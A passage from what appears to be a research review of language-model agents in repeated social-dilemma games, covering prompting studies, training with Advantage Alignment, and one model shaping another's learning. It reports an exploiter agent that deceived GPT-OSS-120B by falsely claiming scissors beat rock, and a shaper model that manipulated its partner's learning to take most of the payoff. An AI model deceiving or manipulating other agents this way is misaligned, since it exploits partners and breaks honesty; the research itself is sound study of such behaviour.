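Written reasoning often made the decline worse. With 80 rounds visible, Llama 3.3 cooperated 100% of the time when it gave only its decision and 6.9% when it reasoned first. This case is extreme because the researchers picked the game in which each model did worst.

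### Why the prompting studies disagree

| Study | Models | Rounds | Goal in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tewolde and colleagues, no mechanism | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-30B | 1 | Own points |
| Yao and colleagues, cooperative prompt | Gemini Pro | 10 | Own total, with advice on how to cooperate |
| Huynh and colleagues, standard prompt | GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 10 | None |
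| Liu and colleagues | Gemma 3, GPT-OSS-20B and 120B, Llama 3.3, Llama 4 Scout, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder | Up to 500 | Long-term reward |
| Willis and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, GPT-5.4 Mini | 20 | Group's interest or own |

Much of the apparent conflict between findings comes from comparing single-round games with repeated ones. Defection was nearly universal in *CoopEval* when games were played once, because an agent told to maximise its own points then has no reason to cooperate. The same agents cooperated far more when the games repeated. The goal given to the agents also matters, as the change in Huynh and colleagues' zero-risk results shows.

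Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer generations of models than those in the table. Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5 are also older than the Llama 4 and Qwen3 models listed beside them. GPT-4o, the oldest model in *CoopEval*, cooperated most without incentives and did worst with contracts and mediators, which suggests that newer models follow incentives more closely. But Huynh and colleagues tested mostly recent models, and the models' contributions hardly changed with the risk, so age alone doesn't reliably predict how a model responds to incentives.

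### Training a model to cooperate conditionally

A cooperative model may stop cooperating when trained on its own reward. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families against copies of themselves in three repeated games. All the models ended up playing greedily, including those that had cooperated at first.

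Trust-and-Split, the richest of the games, includes conversation. In each round, two agents are dealt rock-paper-scissors hands and divide ten coins. Each coin is worth 10 to the agent with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each agent sees only its own hand. The agents exchange messages, and then each asks for a number of coins. If both always ask for all ten, they get five each, and each agent averages 27.5 a round. If they always give all the coins to the agent that values them more, each averages 50. Agents trained on their own reward described their hands honestly and then asked for all ten coins.

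To address this, the researchers used Advantage Alignment, the opponent-shaping method described earlier, which ties how an agent treats its partner to how well the agent has been doing. The table shows the average reward per round that the agent in each row earned against each kind of partner. The agents and partners are all based on Qwen2.5-7B.

| Agent | Partner trained on total reward | Partner trained with Advantage Alignment | Partner trained on own reward |
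|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on total reward | 49.9 | 37.1 | 17.5 |
| Trained with Advantage Alignment | 44.9 | 41.6 | 26.2 |
| Trained on own reward | 50.6 | 30.0 | 27.5 |

Owners can also use these numbers to choose a design. If other owners use Advantage Alignment, a selfish owner should use it too, because it earns 41.6 while a greedy agent earns 30.0. If the others use greedy agents, it earns only about 1 point less than a greedy agent would. An agent trained on the total reward does well only alongside agents trained the same way. The owners' choice therefore resembles a Stag Hunt, in which nobody needs to be altruistic to adopt the better design, but someone may have to adopt it before the others do.

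Piche and colleagues also trained new agents to exploit frozen ones. The agent trained against GPT-OSS-120B, which was set to reason only briefly, learned to take most of the value. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this. The agent trained against the Advantage Alignment agents learned to cooperate. Training exploiters is a stronger test than measuring scores among copies, although it covers only the exploiters found in training.

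The method is not yet reliable. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three runs on another model, Olmo 3, broke down when they used the settings chosen for Qwen. Training needs both agents' learning signals, although the finished agent acts on its own observations. Training against older versions of the agent helped in one game but never produced cooperation without the Advantage Alignment term.

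Liu and colleagues probed their memory result with a lighter form of training, fine-tuning Mistral-7B on samples of reasoning about the long term from the public goods game. With 80 visible rounds, its cooperation rose from 50% to nearly 100% in that game and from 35% to 100% in the Trust Game, which it had not trained on. They selected the samples for their style, not the final action, but 98% ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate unconditionally. Testing it only among copies of itself cannot reveal whether it did.

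### One language model shaping another

Opponent shaping can also let one language model exploit another. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025), two copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, played 20-round matrix games. One was an ordinary learner that updated after every game. The other, the shaper, updated only once every five games and saw a running count of all outcomes, so its training rewarded it for changing how its partner learned.

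| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each on average | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with a changed reward for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

The partner's 0.10 in the Prisoner's Dilemma is less than it would have earned by always defecting. The extortion policies described earlier must leave a partner that learns its best reply at least as well off as under mutual defection. This shaper did better because it first rewarded cooperation and then withdrew the reward faster than its partner adjusted. If the partner kept learning against the finished shaper, it would eventually have reason to defect.

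Shaping benefited both agents in the Stag Hunt, where reaching the better equilibrium was in the shaper's interest. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it benefited both only after Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation above its reward for any other outcome, which amounts to giving it a social preference. When they instead rewarded the shaper with the sum of both payoffs, the equilibrium was for the shaper to cooperate and its partner to defect. They limited each move to a single word-like token, so it remains open whether agents that can talk would be easier or harder to manipulate.
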